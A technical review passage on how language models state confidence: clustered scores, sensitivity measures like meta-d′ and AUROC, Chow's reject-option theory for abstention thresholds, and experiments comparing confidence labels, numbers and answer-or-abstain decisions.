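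*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports the same for Qwen3-32B. The model classified 872 extracts from film reviews as positive or negative and used only eight confidence scores: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. It gave 95 more than half the time.

With scores like these, most changes to a band edge have no effect on the labels, but a few change many of them. No score lies between 75 and 85, so each review gets the same label whether "high" starts at 76, 80 or 85. Moving the start from 95 to 96, however, removes the "high" label from more than half the reviews. The three-label rule would call every review either "high" or "medium", since "unsure" covers scores below 60 and the model gave no scores that low. An abstention zone in that band would therefore never be used, even though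 it would look like a safeguard.

Many scores also fall exactly on an edge. In Dai and Wang's test, both Llama 4 models gave a score of 90 more often than any other, and Llama-4-Maverick gave it in 36% of its replies. In the ten-class rule, "Highly likely" and "Almost certain" share the edge at 0.9, so the label on those replies would depend on which band includes 0.9.

A strict cutoff doesn't help if the scores already cluster at the top. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 in 68% of its replies, and 79% of those answers were correct. A rule that reserved "high" for scores of exactly 100 would still apply the label to about two-thirds of the answers, and about one in five of those would be wrong.

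Merdjanovska and colleagues show how this limits a developer who wants a particular accuracy. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's classifications left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% meant moving to the next available score and rejecting 39.7%. The developer could reject a share between those two only by choosing at random among answers with the same score.

Researchers usually evaluate confidence by plotting accuracy against the share of answers rejected and taking the area under the curve, which can hide the problem. Joining the points with straight lines credits the method with cut-offs that do not exist. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used steps instead, the area for confidence based on agreement among four repeated answers fell from 0.808 to 0.683, and the method went from first to last of the five they compared. The result for token-probability confidence did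 not change, because nearly every answer has a different confidence value.

Their remedy is to use the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. Suppose it gives 0.7 to a 9 and 0.3 to an 8 in the first position, and 0.8 to a 5 and 0.2 to a 0 in the second. The weighted score is

10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0) = 91

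On the film reviews, the method produced 630 different scores instead of eight, and the developer could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. The method treats the two digits as independent, which is only an approximation, and it needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

The finer scores were hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over four datasets, AUROC rose from a modest 0.661 to 0.670. At least for this model, clustering scores at 95 mainly limits where the line can be put.

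### Whether a different scale helps

If a model uses only a few of the numbers from 0 to 100, a shorter scale might work as well or better. Dai and Wang tested scales of five lengths on the six models and an older Llama model. They compared the scales using *meta-d′*, which measures how well confidence tracks correctness, and the *M-ratio*, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. The first three columns below show their averages. The last shows which replies counted as confident at a cut-off of 0.9, after they rescaled every reply to run from 0 to 1.

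| Scale | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Replies above the 0.9 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 19–20 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 46–50 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 91–100 |

Every model did best on the 0–20 scale and had its lowest meta-d′ on 0–5, while its accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point. Dai and Wang tested two of the models at three temperatures, and the advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 was the same size at each. Taken at face value, the table suggests that a developer should ask for a score out of 20 and then apply the band rule.

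Whether to read it at face value depends on what meta-d′ means. Psychologists distinguish a *type-1* decision, which is about the world, from a *type-2* judgement, which is about whether that decision was right. Deciding that a film review is positive is type 1, and being 80% sure of the decision is type 2. The hit and false-alarm rates for confidence labels are type-2 rates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer. A "yes" is a hit if the model's answer was right and a false alarm if it was wrong. If the model gives graded confidence, a researcher can move the line along the whole scale and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each step. The resulting curve is the *type-2 ROC*, and the area under it is the AUROC used throughout for confidence.

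Meta-d′ goes further by measuring how informative the confidence is in a way that can be compared with how good the decisions were. It is the type-1 sensitivity that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Suppose a model separates positive from negative reviews with a d′ of 2, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.5. Its M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by d′, is 0.75, so its confidence uses only part of the information that went into its decisions.

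In the July 2026 revision of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli argues that this calculation makes no sense for open-ended questions. Meta-d′ requires a type-1 choice between two alternatives, such as positive and negative, and a model asked to name a capital city makes no such choice. Researchers can force the calculation by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. Differences between models in this ratio then mostly reflect the shapes of their evidence curves. An earlier version of the paper used the M-ratio this way.

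Servajean and Servajean defend meta-d′ because AUROC has its own weakness: it tends to be higher on tasks the model finds easier. Across their three models and three two-way tasks, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′. The two measures can also rank confidence in opposite orders. DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral telling spoken from written sentences. They would use meta-d′ whenever it is applicable, but accept that its assumptions may fail outside two-way tasks. The two papers therefore disagree little about open-ended questions, for which neither gives a reason to trust the M-ratio.

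Dai and Wang's data are largely of the kind that Cacioli objects to, since their general-knowledge questions have four options and their mathematics problems are open-ended. Their formula for d′ also uses confidence and correctness, with no separate two-way decision. This undermines the M-ratio as a measure of efficiency, but their meta-d′ is still meaningful. They calculate it as z(H) − z(FA) for replies above a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95, which works for any kind of question. It measures how well a single confidence label, such as "above 0.9", distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

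But a single cut-off measures sensitivity fairly only if the two evidence curves have the same width. Suppose the correct answers centre on 1 as before but have a standard deviation of 1.25. With the line at 0.5, the formula gives a d′ of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. With the line at 1.5, it gives −0.4 + 1.5 = 1.1. Sensitivity seems to have risen by 0.2, although only the line has moved. Unequal widths are common. Cacioli divided the width of the wrong-answer curve by the width of the correct-answer curve and estimated ratios between 0.78 and 1.18 in four small models. The ratio in this example is 0.8.

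The advantage of 0–20 over 0–100 in the averages is 0.08, which is smaller than that artefact. The cut-off also falls in different places on different scales, taking in only the top reply on 0–10 but the top two on 0–20. It is, in effect, a band edge applied to clustered scores. The problem is worse in another of Dai and Wang's experiments, which raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60. The M-ratio fell in every model, and in GPT-5.2 it fell from 0.92 to 0.69. GPT-5.2's most frequent score was 95, which counts as 0.95 on the 0–100 scale, above the 0.9 cut-off, but as 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, below it. A model that ignored the new scale and kept writing 95 could therefore appear to have lost sensitivity.

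AUROC would be a better test because it uses every possible line. Dai and Wang report it only for the 0–100 scale, where it ranks the six models in the same order as the M-ratio, from GPT-5.2 at 0.88 down to Qwen3-30B at 0.74, so their ranking of models holds on either measure. They also suggest that models with less varied scores have less informative confidence. The rank correlation between variety, measured by entropy, and AUROC is 0.66, which is weak evidence with only six models, and GPT-5.2 has the best AUROC but only the third most varied scores. The finding that scores cluster doesn't depend on any measure of sensitivity. Neither the advantage of the 0–20 scale nor the poor result for 0–5 has been tested with AUROC.

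Other evidence suggests that the length of the scale matters less than Dai and Wang's table implies. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared 0–9 with 0–100 using the stepped version of their accuracy curve, which needs no fixed cut-off. The areas under the curve were 0.716 and 0.713 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.773 and 0.771 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They did not try 0–20. Scale length also seems to matter little for people. In *The range of confidence scales*, Tekin and Roediger (2017) tested memory for words and faces with 4-, 5-, 20- and 100-point scales and found the same relation between confidence and accuracy on all of them. They also cite an experiment in which people given a 99-point scale mostly answered in steps of five, effectively using it as a 20-point scale.

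The 0–20 scale is still preferable for a practical reason that does not depend on meta-d′. GPT-5.2's scores on the general-knowledge questions had an entropy of 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale, equivalent to using fewer than three values equally often, and 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, equivalent to using about seven. More evenly spread scores give a developer more places to put a band edge where moving it would have a moderate effect.

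Cacioli replaces the M-ratio with the mutual information between confidence and correctness, as a share of the starting uncertainty. This measure doesn't require a two-way choice or bell-curve distributions. For token-probability confidence in four small models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 and ranked the models exactly as AUROC did on both sets of questions. It also matched how much each model gained from abstaining. When Llama-3-8B-Base answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 48% to 74%. In the same test, accuracy rose from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2-9B, whose confidence was the least informative.

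The July revision also withdrew the earlier versions' finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence. The marking program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it didn't recognise them inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected the marking, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

Unlike d′, the mutual information between an answer's label and its correctness changes when the line moves. In the example with a d′ of 1, knowing whether an answer is "high" provides 0.093 bits about its correctness when the line is at 0.5 and 0.059 bits when it is at 1.5. The stricter rule makes "high" more reliable, at 91% instead of 83%, but it makes the labels less informative overall because "not high" now covers 477 correct answers as well as 289 wrong ones. A reader who sees only the labels is therefore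 worse informed on average, but might still prefer the stricter line if acting on a wrong answer does enough harm.

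## Abstention zones and the theory of the reject option

In 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out how harmful a wrong answer must be before it is better to give none. He studied pattern-recognition machines that could either classify a case or *reject* it, meaning return it unclassified. A language model that answers "I don't know" makes the same choice, so an abstention zone is a reject option with its boundaries written as scores. Anyone who sets those boundaries also decides, knowingly or not, how bad an abstention is compared with a wrong answer.

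### Chow's rule

Suppose a question can only be answered yes or no, and "yes" has probability p. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and an abstention costs c. Answering "yes" then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and answering "no" has an expected cost of p. Abstaining is the cheapest option when c is below both, which means

c < p < 1 − c

A zone from 40 to 60 therefore implies that an abstention counts as 0.4 of an error, and a zone from 20 to 80 implies 0.2. At c = 0.5 the zone vanishes, because a blind guess is then no worse on average than abstaining.

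An abstention penalty of 0.4 is high. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, suggest thinking of an abstention as passing the question to an expert. If the expert charges nothing, the penalty for abstaining is the expert's error rate, so a 40–60 zone suits an expert who is wrong 40% of the time. If the expert is wrong only 10% of the time, the model should abstain on every score between 10 and 90. A developer who chooses 40–60 because it looks like the middle of the scale is therefore assuming that the alternative to the model is only slightly better than chance.

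The zone is symmetric only if both kinds of error carry the same penalty. Suppose a model screens for a disease, and the penalty is 4 for missing a case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.4 for abstaining. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, the expected penalty is 1 − p for answering "yes" and 4p for answering "no", so the model should abstain when p is between 0.1 and 0.6. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) therefore look for two separate cut-offs.

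Within a band, the exact probability does not affect the decision. If c is 0.2, the right choice is "yes" at both 0.88 and 0.96. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) use this in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, where they train classifiers to recognise which side of each edge a case falls on without estimating its probability. This favours labels, because although a label carries less information than a score, a reader whose costs match the edges of the bands can decide just as well from the label alone. A reader with different costs needs different edges, which the label does not supply.

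### One threshold for a chosen answer

Most questions put to a chatbot have many possible answers. The model picks one, and its score is the probability that this answer is correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests of such models state a threshold t in the question. A correct answer then earns one point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer earns nothing. If the answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is

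p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This expected score is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but under their formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3.) They object that most benchmarks in effect set t to zero, since they give no points for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that always guesses then outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain.

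*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a smaller scale, with 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, so the expected score is p − t. Both versions lead to the same decision at any single threshold, but their averages over several thresholds differ. An error at t = 0.9 loses 9 points in the first version and 0.9 in the second, so the strictest threshold can dominate the first version's average.

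Both versions are Chow's rule in another form. An abstention falls 1 point short of a perfect score of 1, and an error falls 1/(1 − t) points short. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) points out that dividing both shortfalls by the shortfall for an error gives c = 1 − t. A threshold of 0.6 and a yes/no zone from 40 to 60 therefore set the same penalty for abstaining, relative to an error.

The two scales are easy to confuse. On a yes/no question, a 20% probability of "yes" is good evidence for "no", so the model should answer "no" with a score of 80. On an open question, a score of 20 means that the chosen answer is probably wrong. If a developer applies the 40–60 zone to open-question scores, the model will withhold an answer scored 50 and give one scored 20. For a chosen answer, the zone has to run from zero up to the threshold. The three-label rule meets this requirement because "unsure"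 covers every score below 60. If the model must abstain there, the rule implies t = 0.6, at which one wrong answer cancels out one and a half correct ones.

A threshold below 0.5 never calls for abstention on a question with two options, because the more likely option always has a probability of at least 0.5. On an open-ended question, it can. A model asked for a stranger's birthday may not consider any date even 1% likely, so it should abstain at a threshold of 0.3.

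### When the score is wrong

All of this assumes that p is the real probability of being correct. A scoring rule can give a model an incentive to abstain, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that it does not ensure that the model accurately estimates its chance of being right.

The invented model from earlier gives 600 answers a score of 95, but only 80% of them are correct. That score clears the thresholds of t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, so a model that relies on its stated scores would answer at both. At t = 0.75, each of these answers earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At t = 0.9, each loses 1.0 point on average, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0. The table gives the total points for all 1,000 questions, first when the model uses its stated scores to choose which to answer, and then when it uses the success rates of 80%, 60% and 40%.

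| Threshold t | Penalty | Points, using stated scores | Points, using success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 410 | 410 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 190 | 240 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −600 | 0 |

Overconfidence loses points only when the threshold falls between a score and the actual success rate of answers with that score. It is harmless at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, but not at two-thirds or 0.9. At two-thirds, the model gives the answers it scored 70, although only 60% of them are correct. At 0.9, it gives the answers it scored 95, although fewer than 90% of them are correct. A developer who finds that an abstention zone works at one threshold therefore learns little about how it will work at another.

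Recalibrating the scores would fix this, but it would only raise the total at 0.9 from −600 to zero. No group of the model's answers is right 90% of the time, so the best policy is to abstain on every question. To score above zero, the model would have to separate its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

Forced consistency can also lose points there. When the model chose its own labels, it called 450 of the answers scored 95 "high", and 390 of those were correct. At t = 0.75, someone who uses only the "high" answers earns 390 − 60 × 3 = 210 points. If code has changed every label to "high", the most they can earn is 120.

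A single cut-off is no longer the best policy when the scores contain errors. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) cites an argument from 2000 to this effect about Chow's rule. For example, if a model is overconfident about history but not arithmetic, a separate cut-off for each subject will work better than a shared one.

### Coverage against accuracy

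A developer may not know how much harm an error does, and may just want reasonably accurate answers without withholding too many. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe this trade-off in terms of coverage and *risk*, the error rate among the answers given. Each rule for deciding what to answer gives one coverage and one risk, and the best achievable pairs form a curve. For the invented model, risk falls from 31% at full coverage to 26% at 85% coverage and 20% at 60%, where only the answers scored 95 remain.

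They describe three ways to choose a point on the curve. One is Chow's, which sets a price for abstaining and minimises the average cost:

cost = c × (1 − coverage) + risk × coverage

With c = 0.3, this comes to 0.31 at full coverage, 0.265 at 85% and 0.24 at 60%, so the model should answer only when its score is 95. Another way is to cap the risk and answer as many questions as possible. If the cap is 25%, the model can give all 600 answers scored 95 and a random 200 of the 250 scored 70, for 200 errors in 800 answers. The last way is to set a minimum coverage and minimize the risk. A minimum of 80% leads to the same 800 answers.

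A 25% cap on errors is looser than a threshold of 0.75. The threshold applies to each answer, and at t = 0.75 an answer scored 70 loses 0.6 points on average. The cap applies to the average, so answers scored 95 can offset answers scored 70. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats the capped problem separately from Chow's for this sort of reason. A system can meet a guarantee that "at least 75% of answers are correct" and still give doubtful answers.

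Limiting the total number of abstentions can also affect classes unevenly. Guan and colleagues tested a method that caps only the overall share of cases rejected, on a dataset with 335 positive and 3,842 negative cases. With the cap at 30%, it rejected 73% of the positives and 27% of the negatives. A user would most want the rare positive cases classified, but the overall coverage did not show that most of them had been rejected. Their own method caps each class separately, and it rejected 28% of the positives and 29% of the negatives.

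A threshold fixed in advance commits every user to the same trade-off between errors and abstentions. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), so does a penalty fixed during training. A product that shows the score lets a doctor and a quiz player each apply their own threshold, while one that shows only an answer or "unsure" applies the developer's threshold to both.

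### How much labelled data a threshold needs

To check whether the answers above a cut-off are accurate enough, a developer needs many questions with known answers. If 16 of 20 answers scored 95 are correct, the observed accuracy is 80%, but its standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 75% or close to 90%. Showing that an accuracy of 80% is above 75% by two standard errors requires 256 answers, all with scores above the cut-off. The developer has to repeat the check when the model or the mix of questions changes.

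Jiang studies the harder problem of learning from examples both what to answer and where to abstain. The questions are yes/no, the answers follow an exact rule, and the learner knows only what kind of rule it is. The penalty is 1 for an abstention and K = 1/(1 − t) for an error, where t is the threshold, so K is 4 at a threshold of 0.75 and 10 at 0.9. In the worst case over possible rules, the option to abstain reduces the expected penalty by a factor of at most K/2 compared with never abstaining, which is 2 at a threshold of 0.75 and 5 at 0.9. At thresholds up to 0.5, it does not help.

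How much of this benefit a learner gets depends on the kind of rule. If a machine fails above some unknown temperature, the number of test results needed to get within a given distance of a perfect score is the same, apart from a constant factor, at every threshold from 0.5 upward. If the machine instead works only within an unknown range of temperatures, the number grows in proportion to K, so raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 requires roughly two and a half times as many results.

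A narrow working range could lie in any gap between the temperatures already tested. If every test so far has failed, "it will fail" is very probably right for any one gap but may be wrong for one of them. A learner that abstains in every gap avoids that one error but gives up many correct answers.

Abstention helps most when facts follow no pattern, so that knowing one answer reveals nothing about the next. The learner can then answer the questions it has seen and abstain on the rest, which achieves the full factor of K/2. The remaining loss is the probability that a question never appeared in the examples. Kalai and colleagues connect this probability to hallucination. If 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to be wrong on at least 20% of birthday questions after the first stage of training.

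Jiang's theorem suggests that a strict threshold can take many more examples to learn in one subject than in another, even if both are equally easy to learn when errors and abstentions carry the same penalty. The theorem does not give the number of examples needed to tune a cut-off on a finished chatbot's scores, and real questions seldom follow an exact rule.

### Two reasons for a score of 50

A model might assign a 50% probability both to a fair coin landing heads and to a railway station existing in a village that barely appears in its training data. A 40–60 zone would label both "unsure". The label suits the village question but describes the coin toss poorly, because the odds are known exactly and there is nothing more to learn before the toss.

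Calibration does not measure the difference. If half of such villages have a station, a model that gives them all 50% is as well calibrated about villages as about coins. The difference is in the amount of relevant evidence behind the probability, which John Maynard Keynes called the *weight* of an argument in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence can raise or lower the probability, or leave it at 50%, but it always adds weight.

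Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) organise their survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, around a similar distinction between *ambiguity rejection* and *novelty rejection*. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as abstaining where the right label is unclear, and novelty rejection as abstaining where the training data were sparse or absent. The coin example calls for ambiguity rejection, and the village example calls for novelty rejection. Chow's rule is a form of ambiguity rejection because it depends only on how close the label probabilities are.

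A guess about the coin and a guess about the village have the same expected loss of 0.5, but the loss from abstaining usually differs between them. If it were the same, a single band would work for both. Suppose that looking at a map settles the question about the village and carries a loss of 0.1 of an error. The model should then pass that question on whenever its probability is between 10% and 90%. No map or expert can improve on a guess about the coin, so abstaining there carries a loss of at least 0.5 and the zone disappears. The two questions need different zones, and the score alone doesn't determine which one applies.

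El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse a learner that abstains when it lacks evidence, without using a score. It keeps every rule that fits all the examples so far, and answers only when those rules all agree. For example, if a machine fails above an unknown temperature, and has worked at 60 degrees and failed at 80, every cut-off between the two fits the data. The learner therefore answers "works" up to 60 degrees and "fails" from 80, and abstains in between. A test at 70 degrees would halve the range in which it abstains, but more tosses of a fair coin would not make the next toss easier to predict.

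This strategy never makes an error, and provably no other error-free strategy can answer more questions. With a finite number of possible rules, the share of questions it rejects shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. With infinitely many, it can end up rejecting every question. When the rules are straight lines that separate two groups of points, for example, any learner that must avoid all errors has to do this in some cases. The guarantee also assumes that some rule fits the data perfectly, which is never true of coin tosses.

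For a language model, the more serious problem is that answers to unfamiliar questions may not score 50. A model can give a confident answer about a village it knows nothing about, and an abstention zone in the middle of the scale will miss that answer.

### OpenAI's "unclear" band

A classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023 and later withdrew shows these problems in practice. It estimated whether a text came from an AI and reported the result as one of five labels. The classifier was a language model trained on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* gives the bands and the share of texts that fell into each in OpenAI's own test. The last column below shows what share of the texts with each label would have been AI-written if the test had contained equal numbers of human and AI texts.

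| Label | Band | Human texts | AI texts | Share AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 29% |
| Unlikely | 0.1–0.45 | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| Unclear | 0.45–0.9 | 50% | 34% | 40% |
| Possibly | 0.9–0.98 | 21% | 28% | 57% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 74% |

The "unclear" band, from 0.45 to 0.9, is far from symmetric. If the scores had been real probabilities, it would have suited someone who considered falsely accusing a human writer 4.5 times as bad as missing an AI text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) says the company adjusted the threshold to keep false accusations rare.

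The scores did not match the share of texts that were AI-written. Texts that scored above 0.98 were labelled "likely" AI-written, but in an equal mix of human and AI texts, only 74% of the texts with that label would be AI-written. The share would be about 40% for both "unlikely" and "unclear", so those two labels meant the same thing in practice. But if only one text in ten came from an AI, as might be true of school essays, 24% of the texts labelled "likely" would be AI-written, and a teacher who trusted the label would usually accuse an innocent student.

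The classifier separated AI texts from human ones with an AUROC of 0.66 on the test texts, which were deliberately challenging, compared with 0.97 on its validation set. OpenAI warned that the classifier was sometimes extremely confident and wrong on inputs very unlike its training data. Such texts needed novelty rejection, because their scores fell outside the "unclear" band. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

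The web version of OpenAI's classifier had one abstention rule based on the amount of evidence. It did not score texts of under 1,000 characters, because OpenAI had found the classifier very unreliable on them. A 900-character paragraph got no label, even if the classifier would have given it a score of 0.99.

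## When labels, numbers and decisions are asked for separately

A band rule ties a model's confidence label to its score, and an abstention zone ties its decision to that score. Either rule would change very little if the score, label and decision already agreed, but if they disagree, the rule has to overwrite at least one of them, possibly the better one. Two experiments from 2026 measured this disagreement by asking for the score, label and decision in separate prompts, so that the model could not write one to fit another.

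### One question, three formats

Ghosh and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They took 500 questions from each of six sets, which covered well-known facts, obscure facts, school arithmetic and competition mathematics, and asked for confidence in three formats:

- a whole number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels: "certain", "fairly confident", "somewhat unsure", "mostly guessing" or "no idea"
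- a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

The formats needed rank correlations of at least 0.60 to count as measuring the same thing, a threshold set before the experiment. The correlation was 0.13 between number and label, 0.25 between label and decision, and −0.07 between number and decision.

With a penalty of 2, a model should pass only when its chance of being right is below two-thirds. Of the 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or more, yet the models passed on 27% of the questions with these high scores, or about 3,500 times. An answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.7 points on average, so in these cases the number and the decision cannot both have been right.

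The number was probably wrong more often. On the 842 questions that Ghosh and colleagues analysed most closely, only 28% of answers were correct. At that success rate, answering every question loses an average of 1.16 points per question, while passing loses nothing. Code that turned every 90 into a decision to answer would have cancelled the passes and probably lowered the total score. This doesn't show that the models understood the payoff, since Wang and colleagues found that abstention barely changes as the penalty for errors rises.

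### How much the ceiling explains

With so many numbers near 100, any correlation with them will be low. Suppose that all the replies of 90 or more had been identical, and all the lower ones too. The numbers would then only divide the answers into a top 87.5% and a bottom 12.5%. Even if a finely graded label agreed perfectly with that division, the rank correlation would be

√(3 × 0.125 × 0.875) = 0.57

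This is already below the required 0.60. The limit can be higher with only five labels, but it made the test hard to pass.

But it does not explain results this low. The correlation of 0.13 is far below 0.57, and the 0.25 between label and decision does not involve the numbers at all. A ceiling also pulls a correlation towards zero without making it negative, whereas the −0.07 means that higher numbers went with slightly more passing. This may be because the figure appears to combine all five models. A model that always wrote 100 but passed often could make the combined correlation negative, even if no single model passed more on the questions where it gave higher numbers.

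Other small models have the same ceiling. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models, two of which were also in the Qwen2.5 experiment, 524 trivia questions. On average, 91.7% of the numeric replies were 95 or more. The few lower numbers were somewhat informative, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.68. The models' average confidence in a question correlated with its difficulty at 0.50.

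Cacioli also tried to collect labels from these models, using the ten-class scale from the DeepMind experiments. Five of the seven then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, compared with at least 59% with the numeric prompt. This may be because the models had to rate "the answer above" before they had written one, whereas the DeepMind prompt supplies the answer.

### Good calibration with little resolution

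The labels in the Qwen2.5 experiment had a lower calibration error than agreement among ten sampled answers, but only half the resolution. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the decomposition that separates these two properties in 1973. It groups answers by their stated confidence. If a group contains a share w of all answers, has stated confidence s and success rate r, and the overall success rate is m, then

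calibration error = sum of w × (s − r)²

resolution = sum of w × (r − m)²

uncertainty = m × (1 − m)

For the invented model with scores of 95, 70 and 50, the resolution is 0.60 × 0.11² + 0.25 × 0.09² + 0.15 × 0.29² = 0.0219. More than half of it comes from the 150 answers scored 50, because their success rate of 40% is 29 points below the average of 69%. Recalibrating the scores changes s but not r, so the resolution stays the same as long as the groups do.

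A simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a confidence method can score without using the model's answer. The simulated questions ranged evenly from trivial to impossible. One method gave as its confidence the true chance that the model would answer each question correctly. Its Brier score was 0.17, compared with 0.25 for always stating 50%, and its AUROC was 0.83, even though it gave the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question.

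The labels in the Qwen2.5 experiment may have benefited in a similar way. The 842 questions came from ten combinations of model and question set, and Ghosh and colleagues appear to have recalibrated the labels separately for each. That would explain some of the labels' good calibration and would let the label-based confidence reflect how hard each set was, whatever label the model chose. Recalibration raised the correlation between the models' stated confidence and a probe of their activations from 0.09 to 0.83, and the researchers attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty.

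Even with this help, the labels' resolution was only 16% of the uncertainty term, compared with 25% for the probe and 31% for agreement between samples. The labels were better by about 0.006 in calibration error but worse by 0.032 in resolution. In nine of the ten combinations, the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.50, so the three-label rule would mark every answer in those nine "unsure". That is reasonable when most answers are wrong, but it doesn't help a reader find the correct ones.

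### Confidence that predicts the decision better than the truth

Kumaran tested larger models with a design adapted from other researchers' experiments on rodents, in which the animal chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. The language model first answers a question, then rates its answer in separate calls, once on the ten-class scale and once with a number from 0 to 100. Neither prompt mentions abstaining. In a further call, the model sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

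This lets us compare two AUROCs for the same confidence report. The usual one measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and the other measures how well it separates the answers the model later commits to from those it withholds. Kumaran subtracts the AUROC for correctness from the AUROC for the decision, so a positive gap means that confidence predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness. Gemma 4's labels on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had an AUROC of 0.80 for the decision and only 0.53 for correctness.

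The table gives the results for four models that answered without reasoning at length. MMLU-Pro is a harder benchmark with ten options per question.

| Questions | Model | Label–number correlation | Gap for labels | Gap for numbers | Gap for token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.38 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | 0.51 | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
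| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 0.51 | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | 0.36 | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 0.03 | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.39 | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | 0.46 | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

Labels and numbers agreed better here than in the small Qwen2.5 models, but a correlation of 0.5 still leaves a lot of disagreement. One of the two very low correlations is due to a ceiling effect, since Gemma 4 gave a score of 100 in 292 of its 296 valid numeric replies on MMLU-Pro.

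The gap was positive for labels in all eight rows and for numbers in six. For token-probability confidence, it exceeded 0.05 in only two rows, both on SimpleQA. The decision prompt warned the model to be careful. Without the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the pattern remained. Kumaran also tested labels in four reasoning models on four benchmarks and found a positive gap in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

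### Could a simple cut-off produce the gap?

A model that simply abstained when its score fell below a cut-off would also show a gap. Suppose the invented model abstains whenever its score is 50. The score then predicts the decision perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but still predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.67. The gap is 0.33 even though the score is only an estimate of correctness. Kumaran accepts that a cut-off could produce the gaps in the table and uses another analysis to rule out that explanation.

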